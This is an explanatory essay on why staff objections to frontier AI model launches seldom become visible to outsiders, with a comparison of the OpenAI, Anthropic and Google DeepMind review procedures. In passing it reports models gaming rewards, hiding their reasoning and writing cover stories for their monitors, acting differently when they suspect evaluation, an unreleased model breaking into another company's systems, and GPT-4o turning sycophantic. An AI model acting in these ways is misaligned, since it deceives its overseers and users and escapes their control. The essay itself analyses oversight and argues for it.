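# Why internal safety dissent before AI model launches rarely becomes legible to outsiders

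## What is internal safety dissent, and what would make it legible?

AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic release new models several times a year, usually with two documents. The announcement describes what the model can do, what it costs and who can have it. The longer system card describes the company's tests of the model, the results and the safeguards. On November 17, 2026, OpenAI published *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, in which it promised "a new standard for professional work", and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which has chapters on biological, chemical and cyber capabilities. Anthropic had published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) eight days earlier, also with a system card.

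Companies can be frank in these cards. OpenAI reported that both GPT-6.2 models reach "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework (a company's published policy on which risks it tests for, what it does at each level of risk and who decides). It also reported that the models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026), reading the card as an outsider in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credited OpenAI with reporting this plainly. But the verdicts Mowshowitz quotes begin with "we determined", and that wording would be the same whether everyone involved agreed or someone on the biology team had asked for two more weeks and lost the argument.

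### Objections to a launch, and alarm in general

Internal safety dissent is an objection that someone working for the company raises, on safety grounds, to a launch, its timing or its conditions. Launching a model means making it available to customers or the public, and the launch decision includes the choice of safeguards. A dissenter may therefore support the release itself. For example, if the company plans to switch off a biology filter for some customers, someone who wants to release the model with the filter on for everyone is dissenting.

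The definition excludes a bad test result unless somebody argues that it should change the launch. It also excludes a complaint that the model costs too much to run, because that isn't about safety. A critical report from an outside evaluator, an organisation independent of the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety claims, may matter a great deal, but it isn't internal dissent.

The most important distinction here is between launch-specific dissent, which concerns one identified release, and general alarm. Suppose that four days before a launch, an engineer tells the head of safety in writing that the filter for biology questions let through 4 of 50 dangerous test requests after the latest update, up from none in the previous version. The engineer asks for a week to fix it. This is launch-specific dissent. Suppose that in the same month a colleague tells a reporter that the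 company is racing, that its leaders no longer listen to the safety staff, and that the next few models could be catastrophic. This is general alarm. The colleague may be right, and may even be worrying about the bigger problem, but the warning is too general to give anyone grounds for reopening a particular launch decision.

Most of what the public hears from inside AI companies sounds more like general concern than dissent over a specific launch. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites a 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", in which current and former employees of AI companies asked for the freedom to raise concerns but did not object to any particular model.

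### What an outsider would need to know

Dissent is legible when an outsider (a customer, a legislator, a journalist, a researcher at a university) can learn four things about it:

1. which decision it concerned;
2. what the person objected to;
3. why;
4. how the company resolved it.

The engineer's message would meet every criterion if it became public together with the reply. Without the reply, outsiders would know that the filter leaked but not whether anyone fixed it, and many would assume that no one had. An objection can be legible without the engineer's name, and even a mistaken one is legible if it comes with a good answer.

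Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies, yet the report is hard for outsiders to use. The reasons for alarm are clear. The sources said that models which learn by trial and error get better at gaming their rewards, and that the most advanced ones hide their reasoning or write cover stories for the people monitoring them. The objection is less clear, because some of the worried people would keep the strongest models for internal use, while others would stop training new ones. No specific decision is at issue, since the fears concern unreleased models in general rather than a particular launch. The resolution is also unclear, because both companies replied too generally for an outsider to match either reply to any one person's objection. OpenAI's spokesperson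 pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's said the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and mentioned delays to the training of a recent model for security reasons.

The employees whom Mills reported on spoke before the release, which launch-specific dissent often fails to do. Timeliness is a separate requirement, in addition to the four tests. If the engineer's message surfaced in a lawsuit two years later, it could be complete in every detail and still come too late to help a hospital that was choosing a model at launch or a regulator that was deciding whether to ask questions. The company might have retired the model by then. Late disclosure can still help courts and people writing the next law.

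Companies sometimes publish even the official documents after launch. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, Google's version of the system card. A spokesperson said on April 2 that one was "forthcoming", but Google still hadn't published it a week later. Earlier that year, OpenAI had published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks after releasing the tool. If either company had wanted to record a disagreement in the card, customers would have read about it only after they had started using the product.

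### The steps between an objection and the public

An objection has to get through several stages before an outsider can read it, and it can stop at any of them.

Somebody has to notice a problem before anyone can object to it. That takes access to the tests, time to look at them, and a model that behaves in testing as it will in use, so that its flaws show up. The last of these is becoming less reliable. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) excerpts the Claude 5.2 release, in which Anthropic reported that both models voice suspicion of being under evaluation more often than its other recent models, and that this makes it harder to judge how they will act in real settings.

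The person then has to speak up. As a rough benchmark from ordinary workplaces, ECI (2023), which surveys employees around the world about ethics at work, found that almost two thirds had observed misconduct in the previous twelve months. According to Jaeger, 72% of those said they reported it, so more than a quarter did not. The figure is a poor guide to AI launches, because misconduct usually means that someone broke a rule, whereas an objection to a launch is often a judgement about an uncertain risk. Such a judgement is probably easier to keep to oneself. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) gives reasons why AI staff in particular might stay quiet. It notes that a launch can act as a collective reward, so an objection threatens a benefit colleagues share, and that legal exposure and confidentiality agreements can also make people careful. Some may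 not know where to raise a concern. One insider quoted in *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal to AI firms to publish their whistleblowing policies, found it "uncomfortable to inquire about them directly".

Dissent also needs a written record to become legible, because a concern voiced in a meeting can be lost when the meeting ends. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's commitment to document relevant reports to its Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. The group is an internal body that makes recommendations on capability levels and safeguards. This commitment goes further than a promise to listen, but it doesn't cover objections that a team leader settles informally before they reach the group.

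Someone may then need to escalate the objection to a person with more authority, up to the chief executive or the board. The objection must then be recorded in a document, and its meaning can change in the process without anyone lying. In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it now assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, because of recent incidents. This is useful candour about the company's view, but a reader couldn't tell from that statement whether a member of staff had argued for "moderate".

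Finally, the document has to reach outsiders. The passage from OpenAI's framework gives employees, but not outsiders, the right to ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information.

**An illustration with invented numbers.** Suppose that people at a company notice 100 problems worth objecting to, and that half of the objections pass each of the five steps after noticing: speaking, recording, escalation, survival into a document, and publication. The share that arrives is

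0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.03125,

or about 3 of the 100. With a far more generous rate of 80% at every step, about 33 would arrive. No single stage has to be scandalous for most objections to disappear along the way.

The rate of one half is made up, and no one has measured the real rates. Multiplying the same rate five times also assumes that the steps are independent, which they are not. If passing each step depended only on the objector's seniority, the senior half would pass all five and the junior half would fail at the first, so 50 objections would get through instead of 3. Fewer than 3 would get through if the objections grave enough to reach the chief executive were the ones that the company's lawyers most wanted to keep out of a public document, as they may be. A leak can also carry an objection from the first conversation straight to a newspaper. The arithmetic only shows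 why a company could have plenty of internal argument and almost no public trace of it.

### The unknown total

Outsiders see only the objections that become public. Suppose they know of ten. If 3% of objections become public, staff raised about 330; if half do, staff raised 20. The same ten cases could come from a company where staff object constantly but without effect, or from one where they seldom object and are usually heard publicly.

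The claim that launch dissent rarely becomes legible could mean that the public record contains few legible cases, which anyone can check, or that only a small share of all objections becomes legible. Checking the second claim requires the total number of objections, which nobody outside the companies has. The companies probably don't have it either, if many objections are never recorded. Better data exist for drug approvals in the United States, where the regulator must publish its reviewers' files, so *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration* (MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) could report that 42 of 174 approval packages recorded at least one disagreement.

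The cases that do surface are also an unrepresentative sample. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns at AI companies, has collected case studies from AI and the wider technology industry. AIWI observed that in most of them, people had raised the concern internally first and usually went outside after that failed. People whose managers fix the problem have no reason to call a journalist, so the surfaced cases make companies look less responsive than they are. But the sample also leaves out people who objected, got nowhere and dropped the matter, and people who never spoke up, which makes companies look better than they are. Outsiders cannot tell which omission is larger.

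Companies could help outsiders gauge how much internal safety dissent exists by publishing counts of internal reports and what became of them. As of 2025, according to *Call on AI Companies*, none of the major AI companies released such outcome data. The Information reported that one company sent the AI Whistleblower Initiative a cease-and-desist letter when it campaigned for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. The Initiative has since launched an anonymous survey for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, which covers the concerns people could raise, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels exist. The answers should help explain why people keep quiet, but they won't show how much dissent there is overall, because people with a grievance may be more eager than others to respond, or more afraid to.

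### Innocent explanations

Silence about dissent is weak evidence of suppression, since there are several ordinary reasons why an objection might never reach the public.

The company may have resolved an objection before launch. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had the system pass certain cyber, biology and chemistry requests to a less capable model, and the company's head of product management called the approach "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Suppose a researcher had objected to an earlier plan without this rerouting, and the company had added it in response. Outsiders would see only the safeguard. Nobody would have hidden anything relevant to their safety from them, but they would have no way to credit the company for listening.

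An internal objection may be minor. Any large group of careful reviewers will quibble about the wording of a warning or the choice of a test, and a system card that listed every objection would make the serious ones hard to find.

The objection may be mistaken. For example, the engineer's 4 dangerous requests may turn out to be harmless ones that somebody mislabelled. This explanation deserves slightly more suspicion than the others, because the people who judge the objection mistaken are often the people who want to launch. An outsider would therefore want to see their reasons.

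Publishing the details of an objection could also help an attacker. If a company reveals that a filter fails on a particular kind of request, attackers can exploit the failure until someone repairs the filter. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) broadly favours openness about how companies use their own models, but accepts that details of safeguards could help adversaries or misaligned models evade them, and could expose a company's working methods to competitors. The security risk is a much stronger reason to withhold the full reasoning behind an objection than to withhold a bare statement that a reviewer objected to the launch date because of the biology safeguards and that a named executive overruled the objection. Even the bare statement would show an attacker where to start looking, so a company might fairly wait to publish it until it has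 fixed the weakness. After that, security is no longer a reason to withhold the statement.

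## How is a launch decision made, and where can someone object?

The engineer with the leaking biology filter now has to find someone who can hold the launch, and very few people at the largest AI companies can. Staff test the model and write up the results, a group of senior people reviews them, and usually the chief executive makes the final decision. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists internal and external oversight among the elements that companies' safety frameworks share. But the frameworks differ in the details that determine whether an objector can stop a launch, delay it or only be heard.

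### OpenAI: tests, advice and a decision

The second version of OpenAI's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is the best guide to who decides on a launch, though OpenAI is rewriting it and parts may change. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company announced the rewrite in August 2026 because an unreleased model had broken into another company's systems and a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the top level for cyber capability. OpenAI was still using the framework's thresholds on September 1, when it confirmed Astra's rating in *Path to Astra*.

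An objection first has to concern a risk that the framework covers. OpenAI tracks three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. The harm must also be severe enough to kill or badly injure thousands of people, or to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. In 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework, so the procedure isn't designed to handle an employee's objection that a new model is too good at manipulating lonely users, even if the employee is right.

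For a launch that the framework covers, the steps are:

1. Staff run automated tests and compile a Capabilities Report, which should include anything that affects how to read the results.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper tests, including by outside experts.
3. Staff write a Safeguards Report on how severe harm could happen, how well each safeguard works, what risk remains and where the information is weak.
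4. The group recommends the launch, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes other conditions.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides.

The engineer's best chance to object is through the Safeguards Report. The report covers how well safeguards work, so its author can tell the advisory group that a filter lets through 4 of 50 dangerous requests without bypassing any superiors. An engineer on a neighbouring team has to persuade the author to include the problem.

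OpenAI's framework doesn't assign the tests to a named team. The company has long had a preparedness team for catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded this team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team remained.

The advisory group depends heavily on the executives it advises. They appoint its members and its chair for one-year terms and can reappoint them. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, and nothing in the framework requires a vote or a minority opinion. If four of seven members wanted another week of testing and the chair did not, the chair could recommend the launch, and the chief executive might never learn that the group had split. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* defended the rotation as balancing continuity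 with "fresh and timely perspectives", and added that the company had consolidated all its safety governance under the group.

Even a united group can't block a launch. Under OpenAI's framework, leadership can decide without the group's participation, and the group has no power to "filibuster". This is defensible, because somebody has to be accountable for the decision, and a committee that could stall forever would give its most cautious member a veto. But it also means that the people whose job is to weigh the risk can only advise, and an engineer who convinces all of them may still fail to stop the launch.

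An objector at OpenAI can cite the company's promise not to deploy a model with "High" capability, the lower of its two thresholds, until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An employee who can show that the safeguards fail has a much stronger case than one who only feels uneasy. But the executives who want to launch also have the final say on whether the safeguards are sufficient.

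OpenAI's leadership can also change the framework itself, after a recommendation from the advisory group, just as it decides on launches. The 2025 version called for a halt to further development of any model at the "Critical" level until OpenAI had specified safeguards to match. This threshold had some effect, because OpenAI paused some of its training when Astra approached that level. It then specified stronger safeguards and continued, as the framework allowed. OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that it acknowledges this publicly, keeps its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's and judges that the change adds little to the overall risk.

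In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. In addition to the advisory group's records, it requires a written justification for accepting the remaining risk, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This requirement is useful to a dissenter. If OpenAI had accepted the filter on the assumption that it blocks nearly everything, the engineer's result would show that the assumption had failed. But neither document requires anyone to record who disagreed or to answer them.

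For major launches, OpenAI promises a narrower public account, covering the scope of its tests, the results, its reasoning for the decision and any other context that was "decisive", with redactions to protect safety or intellectual property. A recommendation against launch that the chief executive overruled is arguably part of that reasoning, but OpenAI doesn't expressly promise to disclose one.

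### What OpenAI's board hears

The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive. In its *Update on safety and security practices*, OpenAI made this an independent oversight committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes the committee's authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the board can also reverse a decision.

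The directors also have a legal reason to take objections seriously. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points to agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that require directors to consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, when they decide on safety and security. A director can therefore vote to delay a model on safety grounds without having to put shareholders first.

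How well the committee can use these powers depends on what it knows. Company leadership briefs it on the safety evaluations for major releases, so it normally hears about a disputed launch from the people who decided to go ahead. The committee can demand more information if it suspects something is missing, but the framework gives employees no direct way to contact it. A board can also replace the chief executive, as OpenAI's did for a few days in 2023, but that is poorly suited to fixing a single safeguard such as a biology filter.

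### The reviews OpenAI added in 2026

On November 18, 2026, OpenAI set out a longer sequence of checks in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the model has to pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarised the arrangements:

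- In research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolation from the internet, and relies mainly on containment and monitoring.
- Before employees can use the model in their ordinary work, staff test its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and how easily they can monitor it. At this stage it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code.
- Before the public gets it, staff run more safety tests and go back over the alerts from internal use. Outside organisations test the most capable models.

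This should help objectors, because an employee can raise a problem months before there is a launch date to defend. Internal use also produces better evidence than a test suite. An engineer who has watched the model send confidential files to the wrong place during real work can describe the incident, whereas a test might have produced only a worrying score.

Each review covers a great deal, and the Safety Advisory Group may not see it. 日本時事新聞 says the group may check the decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees them. A team could settle an early objection without the group, perhaps sensibly, and the group might not know about it if the same problem came back at launch.

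OpenAI is also moving towards safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The practice comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and OpenAI was still writing the framework for them.

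A good safety case would make dissent much easier to express precisely. Suppose the argument for a launch rests on three claims: the model can't design a pathogen unaided, the filter stops people who ask the model for help designing one, and staff would notice an attack within an hour. The engineer could object to the second claim alone, and a reviewer would have to repair that claim or explain why the argument holds without it. But OpenAI's September guidelines concern training, so they don't yet guarantee a safety case for each launch.

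Reviews at OpenAI can end in a refusal to launch. On September 28, 2026, CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the company had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". This is good evidence that safety concerns can stop a launch, but it doesn't show that any employee had to fight for the decision.

### Anthropic: a shared decision

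Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, creates a Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member whose job is to make sure the company follows the policy. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, staff tested a model against capability thresholds and wrote reports on its capabilities and, where necessary, its safeguards. The chief executive and the officer then made the launch decision together.

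On paper, Anthropic's procedure gave an objector more influence than OpenAI's does. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, while Anthropic's officer had the duty of approving deployment decisions. An engineer who persuaded the officer would have won over one of the two decision-makers. But the policy didn't specify what would happen if the officer and the chief executive disagreed, and an officer who works for the chief executive may find it hard to hold out for long.

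Version 2.2 also dealt with internal criticism more directly. Anthropic undertook to ask teams with relevant knowledge for feedback on the reports, and to send its decision, the report and that feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The Trust, a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose some of its directors, could not veto a launch. OpenAI makes no equivalent promise to send staff feedback to its board. The feedback was a limited check on launches, because Anthropic expected to gather it before the decision mainly on high-stakes questions and otherwise used it to improve later assessments.

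In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with version 3, dropping its promise to hold back a model whenever it couldn't assure adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Employees could previously object that a required safeguard was missing and the policy therefore forbade the launch. Now they more often have to persuade others that the overall risk is too high, which is harder to do from a junior position.

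Version 3 also introduced regular risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances. These give critics inside the company a fuller argument to examine than a table of test scores. But Anthropic publishes them every few months, and a dispute about one launch may arise between reports. The 2025 provisions on internal feedback show how Anthropic has approached disagreement, but they are weaker evidence about the launch of Fable 5.2 in November 2026, which took place under the newer policy.

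### Google DeepMind: approval by committee

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework applies its strictest checks to models that reach "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Staff must prepare a safety case for such a model, and the company cannot release it generally until the appropriate governance body finds the case adequate. The February 2025 version named several possible reviewers, including the company's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended safety case reviews to some large-scale internal uses.

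A committee that has to approve the safety case has more power to stop a launch than one that only gives advice. If the engineer could convince the council that the filter didn't work, the launch should stop until somebody fixed it. But it's hard to find out whom to convince, because the framework doesn't name an individual who decides. It also doesn't require the council to record a dissenting view or reply to the person who raised it. The framework does promise to inform governments, where this would help, if a model poses a serious risk to public safety that the company hasn't dealt with. But that promise depends on the company itself concluding that there is such a risk, so it wouldn't cover an employee whom the council had overruled.

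### Hotlines and written policies

All three companies also have channels outside the launch procedure. Any OpenAI employee can use the company's Raising Concerns Policy, published in October 2024, to report a possible violation of the *Preparedness Framework* or a concern about how the company is implementing it. OpenAI commits to track and investigate possible violations and runs a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, staff could report noncompliance anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or go to the board if the report was about the officer, and were promised protection from retaliation. Google has a general compliance helpline for the whole company that accepts anonymous reports.

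These channels are compliance systems built to find violations, but most launch dissent is disagreement about judgement. If a manager skipped a required test, an investigator can identify the rule and the breach. If the staff ran every test and the engineer thinks that 4 failures in 50 is too many, the investigator may correctly conclude that nobody broke the policy. OpenAI's wording about implementation leaves some room for this second kind of complaint. Anonymity also offers less protection when only five people have seen the test results.

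The clearest right of appeal at OpenAI covers decisions about disclosing model misalignment, not launch decisions. In September 2026, the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how it will disclose cases in which its models behave in ways their developers didn't intend. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that any employee may flag a case. The company aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. An employee who wants to disclose a case and is overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

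An objection to a launch gets much less procedure than this. The *Preparedness Framework* sets no deadline for answering an objection and provides no appeal if the advisory group rejects it. It does have a fast track for severe risks that develop suddenly, which might help an engineer who finds a serious flaw four days before release. OpenAI could use its existing disclosure process for launch objections too.

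Employees may also become able to raise concerns with outside evaluators. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models and safeguards from within the company, under protocols that cover discussions with employees and the resolution of disputes. An evaluator who hears the same worry from several engineers could test it independently and perhaps publish the result without identifying any of them.

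In its July 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that OpenAI was the only company it assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy. Employees can check their protections in a published policy without asking anyone, which matters if asking would attract attention, but the policy doesn't show whether managers follow it.

The table sets out the procedures, with the date of the rules where these have since changed.

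| Company | Body that reviews | Person who decides | Record required | Public output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, with oversight by a board committee | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Reports to the group, its decision and reasoning, and a justification for accepting the remaining risk | System card, including the reasoning for deployment |
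| Anthropic | Internal teams give feedback; the board and the Trust receive it (2025 rules) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 rules) | Capability and safeguards reports with internal feedback (2025 rules); risk reports since 2026 | System card and regular risk reports |
| Google DeepMind | Internal governance councils | No named individual; a governance body approves the safety case | Safety case for a model that reaches a critical capability level | Model card, with a separate safety report for some models |

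## What gets written down, and how does an objection change on its way up?

An employee's objection can reach the chief executive in a weaker form, or not at all, even when everyone follows the safety framework's procedures. Reports to decision-makers cover test results, agreed risks and proposed safeguards, so staff have to turn a worry into one of these or leave it out.

### When the scores look good: GPT-4o in April 2025

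In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and accidentally made it sycophantic. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that it had launched the update despite its own testers' unease.

The company had checked the update in four ways:

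- Offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on things like maths, coding and personality, generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations looked mainly for direct harm by malicious users, and at answers to high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide. OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy.
- In A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on real users, the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it.
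- Expert testers, who chat with each new model in what staff call "vibe checks", were less happy. Some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody explicitly flagged it during this round of testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of what it called "subjective flags". It launched the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

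The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night, to limit the damage, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter statement on the episode, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

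The good scores were weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI had added a new reward to the model's training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this probably pushed the model towards agreeing with them. The A/B tests relied partly on the same ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval was bound to do well on them. Only the testers were judging it by anything else.

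It's easy to judge OpenAI too harshly here. The newsletter Interconnects AI pointed out that odd models are common in development, that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with one, and that the testers' impression was one signal against something like hundreds of others. OpenAI also didn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine. If they feel uneasy about half of all updates, their unease is weak evidence against any one of them. Still, the software developer Willison (2025) seems right that OpenAI's biggest mistake was to overrule the vibe checks on the basis of automated evaluations and A/B tests. The company could have held the update for a few days and asked the testers to work out what was bothering them.

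OpenAI has since promised to treat personality, deception and similar problems as possible reasons to block a launch, based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when the A/B tests look good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy to its pre-launch evaluations and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. The promise about qualitative signals matters most to a dissenter, whose objection no longer needs a number behind it to be considered. The new sycophancy test is narrower. It should catch the same flaw if it recurs, but the next unfamiliar flaw will probably begin as a tester's hunch, as this one did.

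Even an objection with numbers can fall short of a company's standard of proof. Take the engineer whose biology filter let through 4 of 50 dangerous requests, and suppose that the previous version had let through none of the same 50. If the update had made no difference and the four failures had landed at random among the 100 tests, all four would have landed on the new version with probability

C(50,4) / C(100,4) = 230,300 / 3,921,225 ≈ 0.059,

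where C(n,4) is the number of ways to choose 4 tests out of n. A manager who applied the common 5% cut-off would report "no significant change", and the statement would be correct. It would also be a poor reason to launch, since a false alarm costs a week and a real leak could help someone make a weapon.

The public knows about the GPT-4o testers because OpenAI chose to disclose their unease on May 2, a week after the rollout. The post-mortem explains what the company decided and how, but it is vague about the objection. OpenAI didn't say how many testers were uneasy, how strongly they put it, or whether any of them asked for a delay. Some may have been talking about style rather than safety, which makes this a borderline case of internal safety dissent. OpenAI was also explaining a failure that users had already noticed. If users had liked the update, the company would have had little reason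 to mention the testers.

### When a manager edits the objection: Google's Bard

Google's employees were much blunter about Bard, the chatbot the company released to some users on March 21, 2023. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg story that ran in Insurance Journal, drew on internal documents and 18 current and former workers. One tester called Bard "a pathological liar". Another found that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third that its scuba diving tips would probably cause serious injury or death. In February, an employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

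A note in a message group doesn't oblige anyone to respond, but a risk evaluation is part of the launch process. In March two reviewers in Google's Responsible Innovation group, which was in charge of upholding the company's AI principles, submitted one on Bard. *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times article reprinted by Communications Today, reported that they recommended blocking the release because they believed Bard wasn't ready despite its safeguards. Two people familiar with the process told the Times that Jen Gennai, the group's director, then took the recommendation out of the document and played down how severe the risks were. Bloomberg reported that Gennai had overruled the evaluation, but did not mention a deleted recommendation or any playing down of the risks.

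Gennai wrote to the Times that the reviewers weren't supposed to weigh in on whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment, and that the edits had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms". Gennai told Bloomberg that the launch hadn't been one person's decision. Gennai had added to the reviewers' list of risks and escalated the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google told the Times that it had limited the release because of these internal debates.

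These accounts conflict over how severe the edited document made the risks sound, and outsiders can't settle that without both versions. But when Gennai replied to the Times, she didn't deny removing the recommendation, and she explained why it didn't belong in the document. Someone can add several risks to a list, delete the sentence advising against launch, and believe the document has become more thorough. The leaders who read it would learn more about what could go wrong with Bard, but might not learn that the two people assigned to study the question thought the company should wait.

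Gennai's rule is defensible, because reviewers who specialise in harms may know little about a product's benefits or its competitors, and a company may want them to describe the risks and leave the decision to others. But the rule also means that leaders never have to overrule anyone. An executive who launches a product despite a document that says "do not launch" has to take responsibility for rejecting the advice, whereas one who is given a list of risks can simply conclude that the safeguards are good enough.

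The group was also under pressure from above. Google had declared a "code red" in December 2022, after ChatGPT appeared. In a recording that the Times reviewed, Gennai told staff that Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, had told executives, "This is the company priority", and then, "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." Bloomberg reported that Gennai had told the group that a product might need to score only 80 or 85 percent on "fairness" to launch, though child safety would still require 100. It also reported that some employees thought Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its rivals. Leaders who shared that view might well have launched Bard even if they had seen the reviewers' recommendation.

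### When the messenger softens the news

Editing by a manager makes a good news story, but objectors and their colleagues probably do more of the softening themselves. Here is how the engineer's warning might travel, with each person writing something true:

1. The engineer tells the team leader: "The filter let through 4 of 50 dangerous requests. We should wait a week."
2. The team leader tells the head of safety: "The filter stops 92% of dangerous requests. We are looking into some failures."
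3. The head of safety tells the chief executive: "The biology safeguards are performing well, and work to improve them continues."

The request for a week disappeared at the second step, and the failures disappeared at the third. The chief executive could then approve the launch in good faith and later be surprised to learn that anyone had objected.

Psychologists have studied this reluctance to pass on bad news since 1970, when Rosen and Tesser named it the MUM effect, for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". Dibble, who wrote a dissertation on it in 2008, calls it a "robust research finding". *It's More Than Self-Presentation* describes an experiment in which researchers gave 309 people either good or bad news to pass on, and had the recipient contact them face to face, by text message or by email. People were more reluctant to share bad news than good, and the channel made no difference.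 The results better fitted a private fear of distressing the recipient than the older idea that messengers are protecting their own image.

If that is right, anonymous hotlines solve only part of the problem. They protect objectors from retaliation, but a team leader may hold back for a different reason, to avoid ruining a colleague's launch week. The experiment's setting differs from an AI company, though. Safety staff are paid to deliver bad news repeatedly to people who expect it, which may make them less reluctant than volunteers in a study.

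Interviews with employees are more directly relevant. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 people who worked full time in fields such as consulting, finance and advertising while studying part time for an MBA. Thirty-four of them (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they considered important. They most often kept quiet about the competence or performance of a colleague or boss. Objections to a launch can fall into this category, because saying "the filter doesn't work" also reflects on whoever built the filter. The sample was small, and the 85% figure doesn't show how often each person kept quiet, so it shouldn't be read as a rate of silence.

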